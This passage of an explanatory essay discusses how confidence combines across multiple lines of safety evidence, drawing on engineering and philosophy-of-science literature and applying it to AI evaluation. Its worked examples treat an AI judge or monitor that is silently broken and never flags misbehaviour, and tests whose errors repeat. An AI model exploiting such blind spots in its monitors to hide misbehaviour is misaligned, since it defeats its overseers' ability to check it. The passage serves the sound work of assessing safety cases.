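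Shared doubts reduce overall confidence when several lines of evidence each support the same claim. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) gives an example in which testing and formal verification both support the claim that a system is fit for use. If one fails, the other still provides some confidence. Barrett and colleagues suggest that diverse arguments like these might reduce the need for extreme confidence in each component, but leave the question open.

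Engineers call this a *multi-legged argument*. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modeled one for a safety system, with a testing leg and a verification leg. They used probabilities to represent the doubts about each leg and the links between them. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. But they also found that adding a second leg can sometimes *reduce* confidence in the claim, even when that leg entirely supports it.

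An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, meaning that it misbehaves in 5% of cases, and a 5% chance that the judge is broken and never flags anything. A working judge catches all misbehavior and also flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts by mistake. After 100 tests with no flags, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.7%. The team then has the same judge read 10,000 monitored conversations, and it again flags nothing. A working judge would have flagged about ten by mistake, so the judge is almost certainly broken. The 100 clean tests are therefore no longer evidence that the model is safe, and the chance that it is unsafe returns to about 10%.

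Giving the legs to separate teams doesn't remove this kind of link. *Combining partially independent belief functions* (2015), on merging information from several sources, counts sources as dependent if they share background knowledge, even if they never communicate. According to the paper, estimating their dependence takes a large number of cases, which a single safety case rarely provides.

Philosophers of science have studied the same issue through the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than an equal amount of similar evidence. *Bayes Theorem and the cMPE-Method* quotes the philosopher Clark Glymour's view that two pieces of evidence differ partly because one allows a test that the other doesn't. By that standard, a second judge reading the same transcripts adds little variety, while the accounting records allow a check that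 the transcripts don't.

The variety-of-evidence thesis has exceptions. In the model from *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a source that answers at random leaves our confidence unchanged. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that when we don't know whether a source is answering at random, consistent results from one source can be more convincing than consistent results from several. François Claveau replied in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013) that unreliable sources may instead be systematically biased. On that assumption, fully independent sources give stronger support than fully dependent ones, but he found that when sources are partially dependent, more independence still doesn't always mean stronger support.

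A small calculation shows why the type of error matters. Suppose a test has only a 10% chance of being sound. A sound test passes every safe model and fails every unsafe one, while an unsound test has a 20% chance of passing any model. Two passes multiply the odds that the model is safe by:

| How an unsound test behaves | Same test twice | Two separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a new random result each time | 3.8 | 2.4 |
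| Always repeats its first result | 1.6 | 2.4 |

If unsound tests give random results, an unsound test is unlikely to pass twice in a row by chance, so two passes suggest that the test is sound. If an unsound test always repeats its first result, the second pass adds no information, and a separate test is more informative. A judge that consistently overlooks omissions is closer to the second case. Rerunning it can show that its verdicts are stable, but the team needs a different kind of check, or a transcript with a known omission, to find out whether they are correct.
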